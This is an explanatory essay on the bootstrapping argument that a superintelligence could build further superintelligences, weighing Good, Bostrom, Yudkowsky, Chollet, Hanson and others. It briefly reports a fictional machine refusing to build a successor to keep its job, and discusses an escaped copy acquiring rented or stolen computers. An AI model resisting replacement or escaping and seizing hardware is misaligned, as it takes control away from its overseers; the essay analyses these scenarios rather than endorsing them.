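# Can a superintelligence build further superintelligences? The bootstrapping argument for recursive self-improvement

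## What is the bootstrapping argument?

The bootstrapping argument concerns what would happen once people had built a superintelligence, meaning an artificial intelligence (AI) system that greatly exceeds humans in virtually all cognitive tasks. It has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Humans can build a superintelligence.
2. A superintelligence exceeds humans.
3. Therefore, a superintelligence can build another superintelligence.

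The name comes from the old joke about lifting oneself by one's bootstraps. People who expect very fast AI progress often extend the argument past its third line, so that the second system builds a third, the third builds a fourth, and later systems far exceed human ability. If they are right, human engineers have to build only one superintelligence, and machines design everything that follows. Otherwise, progress beyond the first superintelligence may still depend on human researchers and their institutions, much as it does now.

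As written, the three lines do not quite form a valid argument. The second premise is not about building, and a system could exceed humans at many tasks without being good at making AI systems. The argument needs a further premise that making AI systems is one of the tasks at which a superintelligence exceeds humans. The statistician who gave the argument its classic form included this premise.

### Good's version

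I. J. Good, a British statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on early computer designs, made the bootstrapping argument in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine would be better at it than its human makers and could produce "even better machines". Good expected people to design only the first ultraintelligent machine, and ultraintelligent machines to design all the later ones. The result, he wrote, would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind. The whole argument takes up a couple of sentences in a long paper that is mostly about neurons, memory and meaning.

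Good also concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention people need ever make, provided that the machine is "docile enough to tell us how to ...". This condition is sometimes left out when the passage is quoted. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013), for example, ends the quotation just before it. The explosion itself does not depend on the condition, since a machine that was not docile could design better machines just as well. But people could not then stop inventing, because they would still have to work out how to control it. Good suggested that the machine might be worth a million times as much to the world as the economist J. M. Keynes, but he was uncertain whether that value would be positive or negative.

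Good also considered a machine that could design a better one but would not. He mentions a science-fiction story in which a machine refuses to do so because it does not want to lose its job. He thought this difficulty could be overcome, because the machine could improve itself gradually by acquiring new equipment, until nobody would recognise it. On this view, self-modification works as well as building a separate successor (an AI system designed or trained wholly or mainly by an earlier one).

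An earlier essay, *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (Good, 1962), describes the process in more detail. It begins with a machine that has the latent intelligence of a small lizard. Good supposed that engineers could probably build one with the latent intelligence of a baby at many times the expense, and one with that of the baby Isaac Newton or better for a small percentage more. Once they had educated this machine and taught it how it was built, they could have it design a bigger and far more cost-effective one. The 1965 paper similarly supposes that doubling the cost of a machine with ordinary human intellect would fairly probably yield ultraintelligence. Good offered no evidence for either guess about how cost rises with intelligence, so a reader who thinks it would be very hard to get far beyond Newton will find no reason in these papers to change their mind.

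Two details in the 1962 essay make Good's position more modest than its reputation. In a note he explained that by "explosive" he meant far faster than has ever occurred before in any science, which does not imply that progress keeps speeding up. He also allowed that machine intelligence might have a ceiling, leaving people with machines that had enormous memories but modest intellects, though he thought it "odds on" that no such ceiling existed. His dates were wrong. In 1962 he guessed 1978, and by 1965 he thought it more probable than not that an ultraintelligent machine would arrive within the twentieth century. However, the step from an ultraintelligent machine to better machines does not depend on when the first one arrives.

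An intelligence explosion depends on one AI creating a second, which creates a third, and so on. Good only implied this repetition, as the philosopher Toby Ord points out in his mathematical treatment, *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026). The philosopher David Chalmers later restated Good's argument with an explicit premise about how much each generation improves on the one before.

### What counts as a superintelligence

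Most writers now use the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term "superintelligence" where Good wrote "ultraintelligent machine". In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom defined it as any intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. Good's similar definition required the machine to surpass people in *all* intellectual activities, including machine design. Under Bostrom's definition, a system could in principle qualify even if machine design were one of its few weak spots.

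Good compares the machine with any one person, however clever. Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, sets a similar standard, an intellect much smarter than "the best human brains in practically every field". He excludes companies and the scientific community because, although they can do things that no individual can, they are not intellects and do much worse than a single brain in many fields. For example, nobody can hold a real-time conversation with the scientific community.

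This choice matters to the bootstrapping argument because individuals do not build advanced machines. According to the same paper by Bostrom, producing a new computer chip in the late 1990s took about 400 engineers, and a modern chip factory could cost more than two billion dollars. A machine might outthink any one of those engineers and still fall short of all 400 working together with their factory. So the "humans" who build a superintelligence in the first premise are a large organisation, whereas the "humans" whom the machine exceeds in the second premise may be single people.

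Bostrom's book distinguishes three forms that a superintelligence could take. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind can do, only much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects working together, and its owners can improve it by adding members or organising them better. The standard for this form is higher than Good's. *Collective superintelligence*, an entry by Leo and Pablo in the Effective Altruism Forum's wiki, gives Bostrom's requirement as performance that vastly outstrips "any current cognitive system" across many very general domains, which would seem to include today's companies and research communities. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a typical human mind but qualitatively much more intelligent, according to Pablo and Leo's *Quality superintelligence*. The usual analogy is the gap between humans and other animals, which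 a chimpanzee could not close however much extra time it had.

Different forms of superintelligence suit different tasks. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading group's guide to that chapter, gives the example of finding a fact on the internet. A person running at ten times normal speed would find it ten times sooner, while ten people searching in parallel would be only a bit quicker than one. Collective intelligence helps when a task splits into parts, though communication between them adds work. A successor might therefore be better than the system that made it by doing the same thinking sooner, doing more of it at once, or having thoughts that system could not have.

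Bostrom held that the three forms of superintelligence are equivalent in the long run, since each could eventually lead to the others. He described them as having different "direct reach" but the same "indirect reach". But a fast mind can gain the reach of a deeper mind only if it can work out how to build one. The equivalence claim therefore depends on much of what the bootstrapping argument is meant to prove, so it does not separately support that argument.

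### What building a model involves

Good wrote about designing machines in general. Today the argument is about a particular kind of AI model, and "building" one means carrying out the specific process developers use to make it.

Engineers train a frontier model (one of the most capable models of its day) rather than writing it line by line. They first write a comparatively short program that sets up an artificial neural network, a web of simple arithmetic operations whose behaviour depends on billions or even trillions of adjustable numbers called weights. During the training run, computers feed the network text and other data, have it predict what comes next, measure the error and shift every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced it. They repeat this across trillions of words, on many thousands of specialised chips, for weeks or months. In a later phase called post-training,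 the developer shapes the model further with examples of good answers, ratings, and practice on problems that have checkable solutions, such as those in mathematics and programming. Successful attempts strengthen the tendencies that led to them. The result is a large file of weights.

Good guessed the outline of this rather well. He expected the first ultraintelligent machine to contain a very large artificial neural net that would learn by positive and negative reinforcement. He also expected its designers to find the right settings by successive approximation, using speculation, theory and experiment.

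That last part takes up much of the researchers' time. Before a big training run, they must decide how to arrange the network, which data to include and in what proportions, and how fast to adjust the weights. They can answer few of these questions from theory, so they mostly train small models in several variants, compare the results and extrapolate to the full size. An idea that helps a small model may do nothing for a large one, so they test the promising ones again at larger scale. Each experiment occupies chips that the company could otherwise use for the main run or for serving customers. Staff also have to collect, filter and increasingly generate the data, and write the tests they use to judge whether the new model is better than the old one.

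Building a model takes thinking (coming up with ideas, writing code and interpreting results), experiments, chips and the electricity to run them, data, and time. A superintelligence would clearly supply the thinking. Intelligence alone would not give it a data centre, though it might need a smaller one.

AI systems already do some of this work. Ord lists cases in which researchers used AI to find better algorithms for adjusting a network's weights, discover a more efficient way to multiply matrices (the operation that makes up most of the arithmetic in training), help write code for new AI systems, and run experiments that improve a system step by step. He calls these minor examples of partial automation, which seems fair because people still chose the problems and combined the results. He adds that leading companies increasingly talk about giving an AI system more and more of the work of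 designing and building its successor.

### Equal, better, accelerating

An article on Gizmodo describes Good's passage as a "simple and elegant proof". The passage is simple, but its weakness as a proof is that it combines three claims that each need their own support: that a superintelligence can build a machine as intelligent as itself, that it can build a more intelligent one, and that the resulting series of machines will accelerate. One can accept the first claim and doubt the second, or accept the first two and doubt the third.

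The numbered argument concludes only that a superintelligence can build its equal. To support this, one has to show that the system has the skills its makers used and can get the inputs they had. The argument is interesting only if "build" means design and train, because counting copies would make the conclusion trivially true. A trained model is a file, and anyone with enough chips can copy it and run it again, which gives an exact equal with no design work. A thousand copies amount to a large workforce, but copying takes no intelligence, and no single copy is smarter than the original.

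More argument is needed to show that a superintelligence can build something better than itself. Good's phrase "even better machines" is ambiguous. A system that far surpasses people at machine design might design a more intelligent machine than they can, or it might design the same machine in a week instead of five years, or at a hundredth of the cost. Only the first of these would make each machine in the series more intelligent than the last, and to expect it, we need some reason to believe that the first superintelligence is not already close to the best that its methods can produce.

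A series of machines can keep improving forever without the improvement speeding up. Suppose each machine is twice as capable as its maker but takes twice as long to build as its maker did. If the first successor takes one year, capability goes from 1 to 2 after one year, to 4 after three years and to 8 after seven. Capability doubles with each generation, but because each generation also takes twice as long, it grows at a constant average rate of one unit a year.

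The gains may also dwindle. Yudkowsky asks about the returns on "cognitive reinvestment", meaning how much additional intelligence a system gets by using its intelligence to improve itself. He introduces the question with the first nuclear reactor, the Chicago pile of 1942. A chain reaction dies away if *k*, the average number of new neutrons each neutron leads to, is below 1, and grows if *k* is above 1. In the Chicago pile *k* was 1.0006, and the neutron level doubled every two minutes. Yudkowsky says he is not arguing by analogy, since uranium atoms are not intelligent. He takes the idea of a threshold from the reactor and sketches three possible futures around it.

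In the "intelligence fizzle", returns are poor. On this view, each further step in performance on most interesting problems requires multiplying the computing power, so an amount of work *w* yields an improvement of only log(*w*). Reinvesting that improvement gives log(*w* + log(*w*)), and so on. If *w* is 1,000 and the logarithms are natural, the first three values are about 6.908, 6.915 and 6.915, and all later values also round to 6.915. A superintelligence of this sort could improve on itself every round, but the gains would quickly become negligible.

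In the "intelligence combustion," returns are just above the threshold. AI systems join a world economy that already reinvests its discoveries and grows roughly exponentially, and they gradually raise its growth rate. Yudkowsky attributes roughly this view to the economist Robin Hanson. In the "intelligence explosion," returns are well above the threshold because an AI, unlike any human inventor, can reinvest its gains in a larger, faster or better-designed mind. Yudkowsky defends a version of this view but treats the size of the returns as an open problem. Good's definition of an ultraintelligent machine is compatible with all three futures, so it does not support his "unquestionably."

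The assumption that progress is limited mainly by brainpower would help to close the gap. In *Superintelligence*, a short essay with the same title as his later book, Bostrom (2009) suggests that human brainpower is arguably the chief rate-limiting factor in the development of civilisation. If that is true of AI research, a large supply of better minds should speed it up a great deal, but they will help less if the research is limited mainly by experiments and chips.

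### Names for the loop

Writers use several terms for these possibilities, sometimes interchangeably. The broadest is recursive self-improvement, a process in which AI systems help make better AI systems, which then help more. Ord uses it both for cases where humans still do almost all the work and for cases where AI does all of it. The term applies whether a system edits its own files or builds a new system from scratch, and whether the gains grow explosively or soon stop. In this sense, recursive self-improvement has already begun in a small way, but that does not imply that anything dramatic will follow.

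An intelligence explosion is recursive self-improvement strong enough that AI progress keeps accelerating. This definition is stricter than the one in Good's 1962 note, and it excludes a general economic boom. Yudkowsky points to a model of Hanson's in which computers running emulations of human brains take over skilled labour, and the world economy doubles in a matter of months. Nobody in that model is smarter than the smartest existing human or invents anything that is.

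A software intelligence explosion is an intelligence explosion that occurs while the stock of chips and the number of human researchers stay fixed. The definition holds these fixed because chip factories take years to build, whereas a better algorithm can be used as soon as someone trains a model with it. In the kind of model Ord examines, AI research labour equals the available computing power multiplied by the efficiency with which AI systems use it. If a discovery halves the computation an AI researcher needs, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, who then look for the next discovery. Ord notes that this is strictly an explosion of efficiency, or of labour, since no individual researcher in the model becomes more intelligent. He regards it as something of a lower bound, because the AI systems could also work on becoming smarter. In the example he discusses, a model by Tom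 Davidson and colleagues, the AI researchers start out only as good at research as a human, so the loop can begin before anyone has built a superintelligence.

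## Does exceeding humans imply being able to build another superintelligence?

Without further premises, exceeding humans does not imply being able to build another superintelligence. The inference relies on the principle that if one agent can do everything another can do, it can also do anything the other has done. So if people have built a superintelligence, a system that can do everything those people can do could build one too. The principle is sound, but it may not apply. A system can exceed people at almost everything and still lack some ability they have, and the people who built the first superintelligence needed more than their own minds to do it.

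With the missing premises written in, the argument looks like this:

1. A group of people, with certain equipment and a certain amount of time, can build a superintelligence.
2. A superintelligence greatly exceeds humans in virtually all cognitive tasks.
3. The cognitive work of building AI systems is among those tasks.
4. The humans whom the superintelligence exceeds include the group that built it, working together as a group.
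5. The superintelligence has equipment and time comparable to the group's.
6. Therefore, a superintelligence can build another superintelligence.

The original argument contains only premises 1 and 2 and the conclusion. Premises 3, 4 and 5 could each be false even if the first two were true.

### Is AI design one of the tasks?

Good stated premise 3 explicitly by counting machine design among the intellectual activities. A newsletter essay, *The AI Explosion Might Never Happen*, assumes the premise by starting with an AI that is slightly better than people at AI design, whatever its other abilities.

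If "all cognitive tasks" includes AI design, then a superintelligence is by definition a better AI designer than any human. But anyone who doubts that machines will become excellent AI researchers can accept this strict definition and doubt premise 1 instead. Suppose a company builds a system that outperforms everyone at law, medicine and mathematics but is a mediocre AI researcher. The system is not a superintelligence under the strict definition, so the argument does not apply to it. It may well be one under Bostrom's looser definition, but then the conclusion could be false.

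Such a lopsided system is plausible. In *Self-improving AI*, the computer scientist John Storrs Hall (2007) predicted that early human-level AIs would be secretaries and truck drivers rather than programmers, because automatic programming was then one of the least developed branches of AI. That prediction now looks wrong, since AI systems help write the code for new ones. But his underlying idea, that a system may reach human level at some jobs well before others, still seems right.

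Hall also asked whether research requires a minimum level of intelligence, which he put at an IQ of about 140. He wondered whether a sped-up AI with an IQ of 100 would just get a lot of work done, while one with an IQ of 140 or 200 would improve itself exponentially. These figures are rough, and he admits that IQ tests do not measure the ability to innovate. But if research has such a threshold, an AI below it will not reach it by running faster.

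A machine that designs AI better than any individual human might still be unable to build a superintelligence, because the makers in premise 1 are an organisation, and an organisation can do things that its most capable member cannot do alone. For example, four workers at a removal firm can carry a grand piano upstairs together even if a stronger colleague could not carry it alone.

### One person or a whole civilisation

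François Chollet, the AI researcher who created the Keras programming library, argued that an intelligence explosion is impossible. He wrote that "civilization as a whole" will create superhuman AI, relying more on books, computers, mathematics and science than on biological brains. He concluded that because no individual human can build an AI smarter than themselves, no individual AI will be able to either.

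Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), answered Chollet in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). He points out that Chollet's conclusion depends on a general rule that no agent working alone can get much further on a problem than a civilisation has after great effort. Chess and Go are counterexamples. Human Go players learn from a vast store of past games and from other masters. The program AlphaGo Zero overtook them all after three days of playing against itself, without studying any human games. Yudkowsky asks why the rule should hold for AI design when it fails for Go.

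AlphaGo Zero is a counterexample to the general rule, but AI design could plausibly still be a problem on which a civilisation is hard to beat. A computer can simulate Go exactly, so AlphaGo Zero could play as many games as its chips allowed and know for certain who had won each one. A researcher who wants to know whether a new method works in a large model may have to train a large model, which takes vastly more computation than a game of Go.

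But Premise 4 requires the superintelligence to match an organisation, which is much more than matching one person and much less than matching humanity. When a laboratory makes a new model, its staff read published papers, buy chips from a manufacturer and take electricity from the grid. A superintelligence working for the same laboratory could use the same resources, which the rest of the world would still supply, so it would only have to replace the laboratory's staff.

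### A laboratory of 1,000 researchers

In a hypothetical example, a laboratory with 1,000 researchers spends three years building an AI system that matches the best of them at every task and works ten times as fast. How much research the system can do depends on how many copies of it the laboratory can run.

Suppose the laboratory has enough computing power (compute) to run 50 copies of the system. Each copy does the work of ten researchers, so together they do the work of 500, which is half as much as the staff. Every copy outperforms every person in the building, but if only labour mattered, the 50 copies would still need six years to repeat the three-year project. It would take 100 copies to match the staff. With compute for 1,000 copies, the same system would do the work of 10,000 researchers and could repeat the project in less than four months.

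The system is equally intelligent in both cases, so exceeding every human does not settle whether it can replace the laboratory. The original argument still holds in the sense that 50 copies can build a superintelligence in six years, but this is a much weaker result than most people have in mind. In practice, the staff would probably keep working alongside the copies. Together they would supply 1,500 researcher-equivalents and finish in two years instead of three, which is a useful but not radical improvement.

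The example leaves out some factors that favor the copies and others that limit them. If each of the laboratory's best researchers does the work of three average ones, then 50 copies do the work of 1,500 average researchers and already outdo the staff. On the other hand, a faster researcher does not make experiments run faster. A training run that lasts a week would feel like a ten-week wait to a mind working ten times as fast. The laboratory also cannot use the chips that run the copies for experiments.

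A much less capable system would do if the laboratory could run enough copies of it. A thousand copies of an AI that was only as good and as fast as a typical researcher would match the staff. Exceeding humans is therefore neither enough nor strictly necessary for replacing a laboratory. Hall similarly thinks that human-level AIs would have to reach the level of research scientists, and form a community, before self-improvement could feed back without limit.

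### Tools, companies and economies

Some critics think that even a count of researchers leaves out most of what goes into building an AI system. Ramez Naam, a software engineer and novelist, argued this in a 2010 essay, which Magnus Vinding's *When Machines Improve Machines* quotes at length. Naam argues that greater-than-human intelligences already exist in the form of groups of people who work together, often electronically, with software and huge stores of knowledge. He says these groups already advance science in ways no unaided individual could.

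Naam's main example is the chip maker Intel, whose teams of people and computers design the next generation of microprocessors. The designers then use computers with these faster chips to run more sophisticated simulations, and design software takes over more of the work from the hundreds of people on each project. Intel is therefore a self-improving superintelligence in Naam's sense. Yet its growth slowed as it became larger, and so did Google's growth in revenue, employees and servers. Naam concludes that neither superintelligence nor the ability to self-improve always leads to runaway growth, because negative feedback tends to slow growth down.

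Vinding extends the point from companies to the whole economy. Intel and Google are tiny parts of the world economy and depend on it entirely. People have always built new tools using all their existing ones, and human ingenuity is only one part of that process. Designing new machines already involves computer calculations that no person could do. Vinding doubts that human programmers are the main bottleneck in making better machines. Even if they were, he argues, a million times as many agents writing software would soon run short of hardware and energy. He thinks asking whether intelligence can explode is basically asking whether the economy can. He accepts that economic growth has accelerated sharply in the past, but he thinks recent trends give some reason to doubt that it will again.

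The economist Robin Hanson argues against a more specific scenario, which he calls a local intelligence explosion. A small team with a single AI system discovers a powerful set of software innovations, and within days to months the system becomes better at innovation or theft than the rest of the world combined. *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em* (Muehlhauser, 2016) reproduces the key passage from Hanson's book, in which he lists fifteen reasons to think this unlikely. He argues, for example, that most research progress does not come from a few geniuses, that progress in algorithms seems to follow progress in hardware, and that the high-level design of AI systems had made only a modest difference to their performance in 60 years of research. He also thinks that brains, like cities and economies, work well because of many capable details. If he is right, a brilliant designer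 could not make an enormous improvement by changing any one part.

Hanson gives these reasons in one dense paragraph. Muehlhauser agreed with a reader who complained that the works Hanson cites support his claims much less strongly than his wording suggests. In the podcast interview *Waiting for the Betterness Explosion*, Hanson and Hanania (2023) discussed another of Hanson's arguments, that firms are already "superintelligences" and improve only slowly. Yudkowsky describes a general form of this outlook, in which no single agent contributes more than a tiny fraction of progress in computer science, and the arrival of human-equivalent AIs does not change that.

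These objections weaken the idea of an accelerating series more than the claim that a superintelligence could build another. Naam's example supports the latter claim, since Intel used each generation of chips to help build the next. His evidence against acceleration is not very strong either, because a company's revenue and staff can grow more slowly as its market fills up, even while its products keep improving. Intel's faster chips gave its engineers better tools, but they did not make the engineers think faster or let Intel copy the best one. An AI laboratory could do both with researchers that are themselves AIs. Still, Naam is right that a feedback loop does not have to run away.

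The claim Hanson criticizes is also far more ambitious than the bootstrapping argument. That argument's conclusion would hold if a superintelligence did the work of one laboratory and bought its chips and tools from others, even if it didn't outperform the rest of the world at anything.

A defender of the argument also has to accept one of two consequences, depending on whether companies count as superintelligences. Bostrom's definition excludes them, which means a machine can qualify as a superintelligence and still accomplish less than the company that built it, as the 50 copies do. If companies are counted anyway, then superintelligences have been improving themselves for a long time without an intelligence explosion.

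### Copies can form a collective too

The novelist William Hertling (2014), in *the singularity is still closer than it appears*, replied to a later version of the argument by Naam, also a novelist. Naam had said that the first human-level AI would not be smarter than the many thousands of scientists who created it. Hertling agrees about the first AI but points out that software spreads. He guesses that the world has a few hundred or a few thousand very strong chess players, whereas millions of computers can run a program that beats the strongest of them. Computers as a whole therefore have far more chess-playing capacity than people do.

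He expects the same of general AI. Suppose the first system needs 10,000 computers. If computing power doubles every 18 months, the same system will need about 100 computers after ten years and only one after twenty. A single AI can thus become many, which Hertling calls an entire civilisation, even if nobody improves its design. Developers today would not have to wait that long, because the chips that train a large model can usually run many copies of it.

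Hall makes a more theoretical version of the same reply. An individual scientist has slow access to long-term memory, grows old and dies, but science as a whole does not have these limits. Hall argues that if people can build a machine with human-level intelligence, they can build one that emulates the scientific community. He finds this the most compelling of the arguments he considers for open-ended self-improvement.

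Copies might even cooperate better than people do. Each new human has to learn everything from scratch, as MIRI's reply to Chollet points out, whereas an engineer can copy what a trained AI knows. Yudkowsky also cites a chess match in which Garry Kasparov, then the world's best player, beat thousands of opponents who coordinated through an online forum and were led by four chess masters. Yudkowsky infers that people pool their thinking inefficiently, presumably because speech is slow, and that a machine would not need a thousand times the processing power of one brain to beat a thousand brains working together.

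This is suggestive, but chess is close to the worst case for a crowd. The players must agree on one move at a time, and a single coherent plan usually beats a compromise between several. AI research is much easier to divide, because teams can run different experiments and share the results. A crowd of human researchers should therefore be harder to beat than a crowd of chess players.

The greater weakness of a collective of copies may be that its members are too similar. Hall worries that a single individual, even one with unlimited memory and lifespan, might become so set in their ways that they stopped making progress. He notes that innovation often needs a maverick who works against the field's orthodoxy, such as Alfred Wegener, who proposed continental drift. A scientific community can overcome its members' biases because those biases differ. A thousand copies of one model begin with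 identical biases and might all overlook the same idea. Their developer could train several different models or give the copies different information and instructions, but it is unclear how much useful variety this would produce.

### Having the skill and having the chips

Even a well-organised collective of copies would supply only thinking. "Can build" can mean knowing how to build something, or also having the means to build it now. A chef without a kitchen can cook only in the first sense. The definition of superintelligence covers cognitive tasks, so meeting it guarantees at most the know-how to build another superintelligence.

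Hertling gives an example of the difference. His hypothetical AI runs on 10,000 computers and has 1,000 ideas to test for improving itself. Each idea takes ten hours to train, one hour to assess, and another hour to check that nothing else has become worse. Testing them one after another takes 12,000 hours, or about 1.4 years, for one round of improvements. The AI cannot run many tests in parallel because it already needs all 10,000 computers to run itself. For this reason Hertling, who otherwise disagrees with Naam about how near the singularity is, does not expect an AI to race past humans within days or weeks.

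But a clever researcher could greatly reduce that figure. Developers already test most ideas on small models first. If the AI could obtain another 10,000 computers and each test used only a hundredth of them, 100 tests could run at once and the round would take five days. An AI with better judgement might also see that only 50 of the 1,000 ideas were worth testing. Skill can therefore replace some of the equipment, but training a model still requires chips.

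In his reply to Chollet, Yudkowsky makes two guesses about this trade-off, without data for either. He suggests that AI researchers whose brains ran 1,000 times faster, and who had access to computers but could not do new experiments in physics or biology, might make progress 50 times as fast. If researchers stayed as they are and got processors 1,000 times as fast, he thinks progress would speed up at most fivefold. If these guesses are even roughly right, thinking limits AI research more than computing does, but speeding up thinking still speeds up progress by a much smaller factor.

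Whether premise 5 holds also depends on who controls the superintelligence. If the company that built it sets it to work on the next model, it can use the company's chips, data, code and records of past experiments. The company has just shown that these are enough to build a superintelligence, so the premise is easy to satisfy, provided that enough chips remain after some are set aside to run the copies. A copy that has escaped onto rented or stolen computers is in a much worse position. Yudkowsky notes that an intelligent system would try to get around such obstacles, for example by buying or stealing access to more hardware. This is a fair point, but the attempt could fail.

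### A copy, an equal or something better

The conclusion is that a superintelligence can build "another" one. A copy would count as another, but making one requires no design work. Retraining falls between copying a system and designing a new one. A laboratory normally keeps the program and data used for a training run. A superintelligence with access to these could run the program again from a different random starting point and would probably get a system of about the same ability. This would require as many chips and as much energy as the original run, but very little ingenuity.

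| What "another" means | Design skill it takes | Equipment it takes |
|---|---|---|
| A copy of the trained file | None | Chips to run the copy |
| A repeat of the same training run | Very little | Chips, energy and data for a full run |
| An equal with an independent design | About as much as the makers had | The same, plus many experiments |
| Something better | Possibly more than the makers had | The same, and perhaps a larger run |

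The argument works best for the first two rows, but the systems they describe would add little except more workers. Independently designing an equally capable system would be better evidence of skill, though a developer would seldom have a reason to pay for one. People usually want the argument to support the last row.

Hall separates the last two rows. If humans can, given enough time, create an AI equal to a human, then by assumption that AI could create another at the same level. But it does not follow that either the human or the AI can improve itself without limit. Intelligence also does not always include the ability to create an equal. Hall remarks that chimpanzees will never create even a chimpanzee-level AI, however long they work on it. The bootstrapping argument avoids this difficulty only because, by premise 1, people have the necessary ability, and the superintelligence has it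 too if it can do everything its makers could.

### The repaired argument

A version that survives these objections has to describe the makers, their work and their equipment more exactly:

1. A laboratory's staff, with particular chips, energy, data and outside suppliers, can build a superintelligence in a certain time.
2. Copies of that superintelligence can do every kind of cognitive work the project required, including generating ideas, writing code, planning and interpreting experiments, and managing the whole effort.
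3. Enough copies can run at once, and cooperate well enough, to do at least as much of this work as the staff did in the same time.
4. The copies also have chips, energy, data and records equivalent to what the staff had, in addition to the chips on which they themselves run.
5. People or machines continue to do the physical work, such as making chips and maintaining the data centre.
6. Therefore, the superintelligence can build another superintelligence at least as capable as itself, in about the same time or less.

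This argument is valid if "can" means having both the skill and the means. It does not show that the system will build another superintelligence. Its owners might forbid this, or the system might refuse, like the machine in Good's story that wanted to keep its job.

Premise 2 is true by definition only if the definition of superintelligence includes all of that work. Premises 3 and 4 are empirical, and satisfying one makes the other harder to satisfy, because a laboratory that runs more copies on its chips has fewer chips left for experiments. A large enough supply of chips would satisfy both. In the example with 50 copies, premise 3 is false, so the copies would have to work with the staff or take longer than the staff did.

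Concluding that the second superintelligence will be better than the first also requires assuming that the copies can use the equipment they have to find and carry out an improvement their makers did not find. This might be easy if the makers stopped because they ran out of time or money, but it would be much harder if they stopped because their methods could not produce further improvements.

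## Can a system build something more capable than itself?

Some critics think extra chips and better teamwork are irrelevant because no system can design anything more capable than itself. They reason that a maker can put into a product only what the maker already has, so the product can at best equal its maker. This objection would also rule out the bootstrapping argument's first premise, since humans who build a superintelligence build something more capable than themselves. A narrower version, compatible with that premise, might still be true. Perhaps a whole civilisation can build a mind greater than any of its members, but no single mind can build one greater than itself.

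### The case for a built-in limit

In *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, Yampolskiy (2015) sketches the general objection as a proof by contradiction. Suppose a program cannot solve a certain problem, then rewrites its own code and solves it. The rewriting was part of how it reached the solution, so the original program could solve the problem all along, which contradicts the assumption. Informally, an agent that can produce a more intelligent agent must already be as capable as that agent.

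The proof uses "can solve" in two senses. A person who cannot multiply twelve-digit numbers in their head may be able to build a calculator that multiplies them instantly. If we count everything the calculator does as something its maker "can do", by definition nobody makes anything more capable than themselves. But the calculator gives answers that its maker could not have given before building it, and the bootstrapping argument is about this sort of gain. Bostrom's distinction between direct and indirect reach separates the same two senses.

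Yampolskiy also cites a result by Mahoney about algorithmic complexity, which is the length of the shortest program that produces a given output. If a program rewrites itself repeatedly with no outside input, anyone can reproduce its *n*th version from the original program and the number *n*. Writing down *n* takes about log₂(*n*) bits, so the millionth version contains only about 20 bits more information than the original. Yampolskiy infers that such a program could gain very little knowledge.

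However, algorithmic complexity is a poor measure of ability. By this measure, the finished AlphaGo Zero was hardly more complex than the much shorter program that produced it, because its extra skill came from playing against itself. The result also covers only closed systems, which excludes an AI that runs experiments or reads new data.

### Evolution, game programs and von Neumann's threshold

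None of the programmers who wrote Deep Blue could have beaten Garry Kasparov at chess, but their program did in 1997. They knew how to make a machine search through possible moves, and the machine did the searching. Alan Turing had suggested a similar approach to intelligence in general. As Hall recounts, Turing estimated in 1950 that about sixty programmers working for fifty years might write an adult mind directly, and proposed writing a child's mind and educating it instead. The makers would need to know how to produce learning, but not everything the machine went on to learn. Developers who train neural networks are in much the same position.

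Game programs are narrow, so a critic could reply that their programmers are still more intelligent overall. Evolution is a better counterexample because natural selection, which has no intelligence, produced human beings, whose intelligence is general. Evolution took billions of years and an enormous number of organisms, so it shows that a process can produce something far more intelligent than itself, but not that it can do so quickly or with few resources.

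The mathematician John von Neumann studied whether machines can build machines more complex than themselves. Living things reproduce without becoming simpler each generation, although we might expect a machine that builds other machines to be more complicated than anything it builds. In a passage that Yampolskiy quotes, von Neumann concluded that there is "a critical size below which the process of synthesis is degenerative", meaning that each generation is simpler than the last. Above that size, automata can produce others that are more complex and have greater potential than themselves, if someone arranges the process properly.

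His design for a self-reproducing machine shows how this could work. The machine has a constructor, which can build whatever a coded description specifies, and a copier, which duplicates the description. If the machine receives its own description, it builds a second machine and gives it a copy of the description. If someone adds to the description, the same constructor builds something more complicated. The constructor can therefore be less complex than its product, because the additional complexity comes from the description.

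This answers the claim that a system can only build things less complex than itself. But von Neumann's threshold concerns construction, and someone or something still has to write the description of a more capable machine. Random mutation and natural selection do this in living things, while in AI research the designer has to do it. The design of a self-reproducing machine gives no reason to think that the designer will succeed.

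### Chollet, Chiang and the dependence of minds on their surroundings

Chollet's claim that only civilisations build greater minds rests partly on his view, set out in a 2017 essay, that intelligence depends on a body, an environment and a culture. A human brain in an octopus's body might not survive more than a few days, and children who grow up outside human society do not develop human intelligence. He concluded that nobody can raise an agent's intelligence indefinitely by tuning its brain alone, just as nobody can raise a factory's output by speeding up only the conveyor belt. He also denied that general intelligence exists, citing the "no free lunch" theorem, under which no problem-solving method beats chance on average across all possible problems.

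Yudkowsky's point-by-point reply for MIRI deals with the theorem by pointing out that almost all of those possible problems have no pattern to find. The real world has plenty of patterns, and some methods can exploit more of them than others. He illustrates this with predictions about a coin that may be biased:

- A fixed rule that always gives heads a probability of 0.73 is ideal for a coin with exactly that bias and bad for most others.
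- Laplace's rule of succession gives heads a probability of (*M* + 1)/(*M* + *N* + 2) after *M* heads and *N* tails. It starts at one half, and after 150 heads and 75 tails it has reached about two thirds. Within a few hundred flips it does almost as well as the fixed rule on the 0.73 coin, and it can also learn that another coin has a bias of 0.07.
- A person can also notice that a sequence alternates between heads and tails. Laplace's rule never does, and keeps predicting about one half.

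A person is more general than Laplace's rule in any world that sometimes contains alternating patterns, even though neither does better than chance across all conceivable sequences. The theorem therefore does not rule out a machine that is more general than a person.

Chollet's point about bodies and cultures is stronger, since every learner needs some experience. But as Yudkowsky says, a learner can need some experience without needing so much that it slows everything down. He asks why it would matter if an AI took three days to learn to use an octopus's body. Neither man's argument settles the empirical question of whether an AI researcher needs three days of experience or thirty years.

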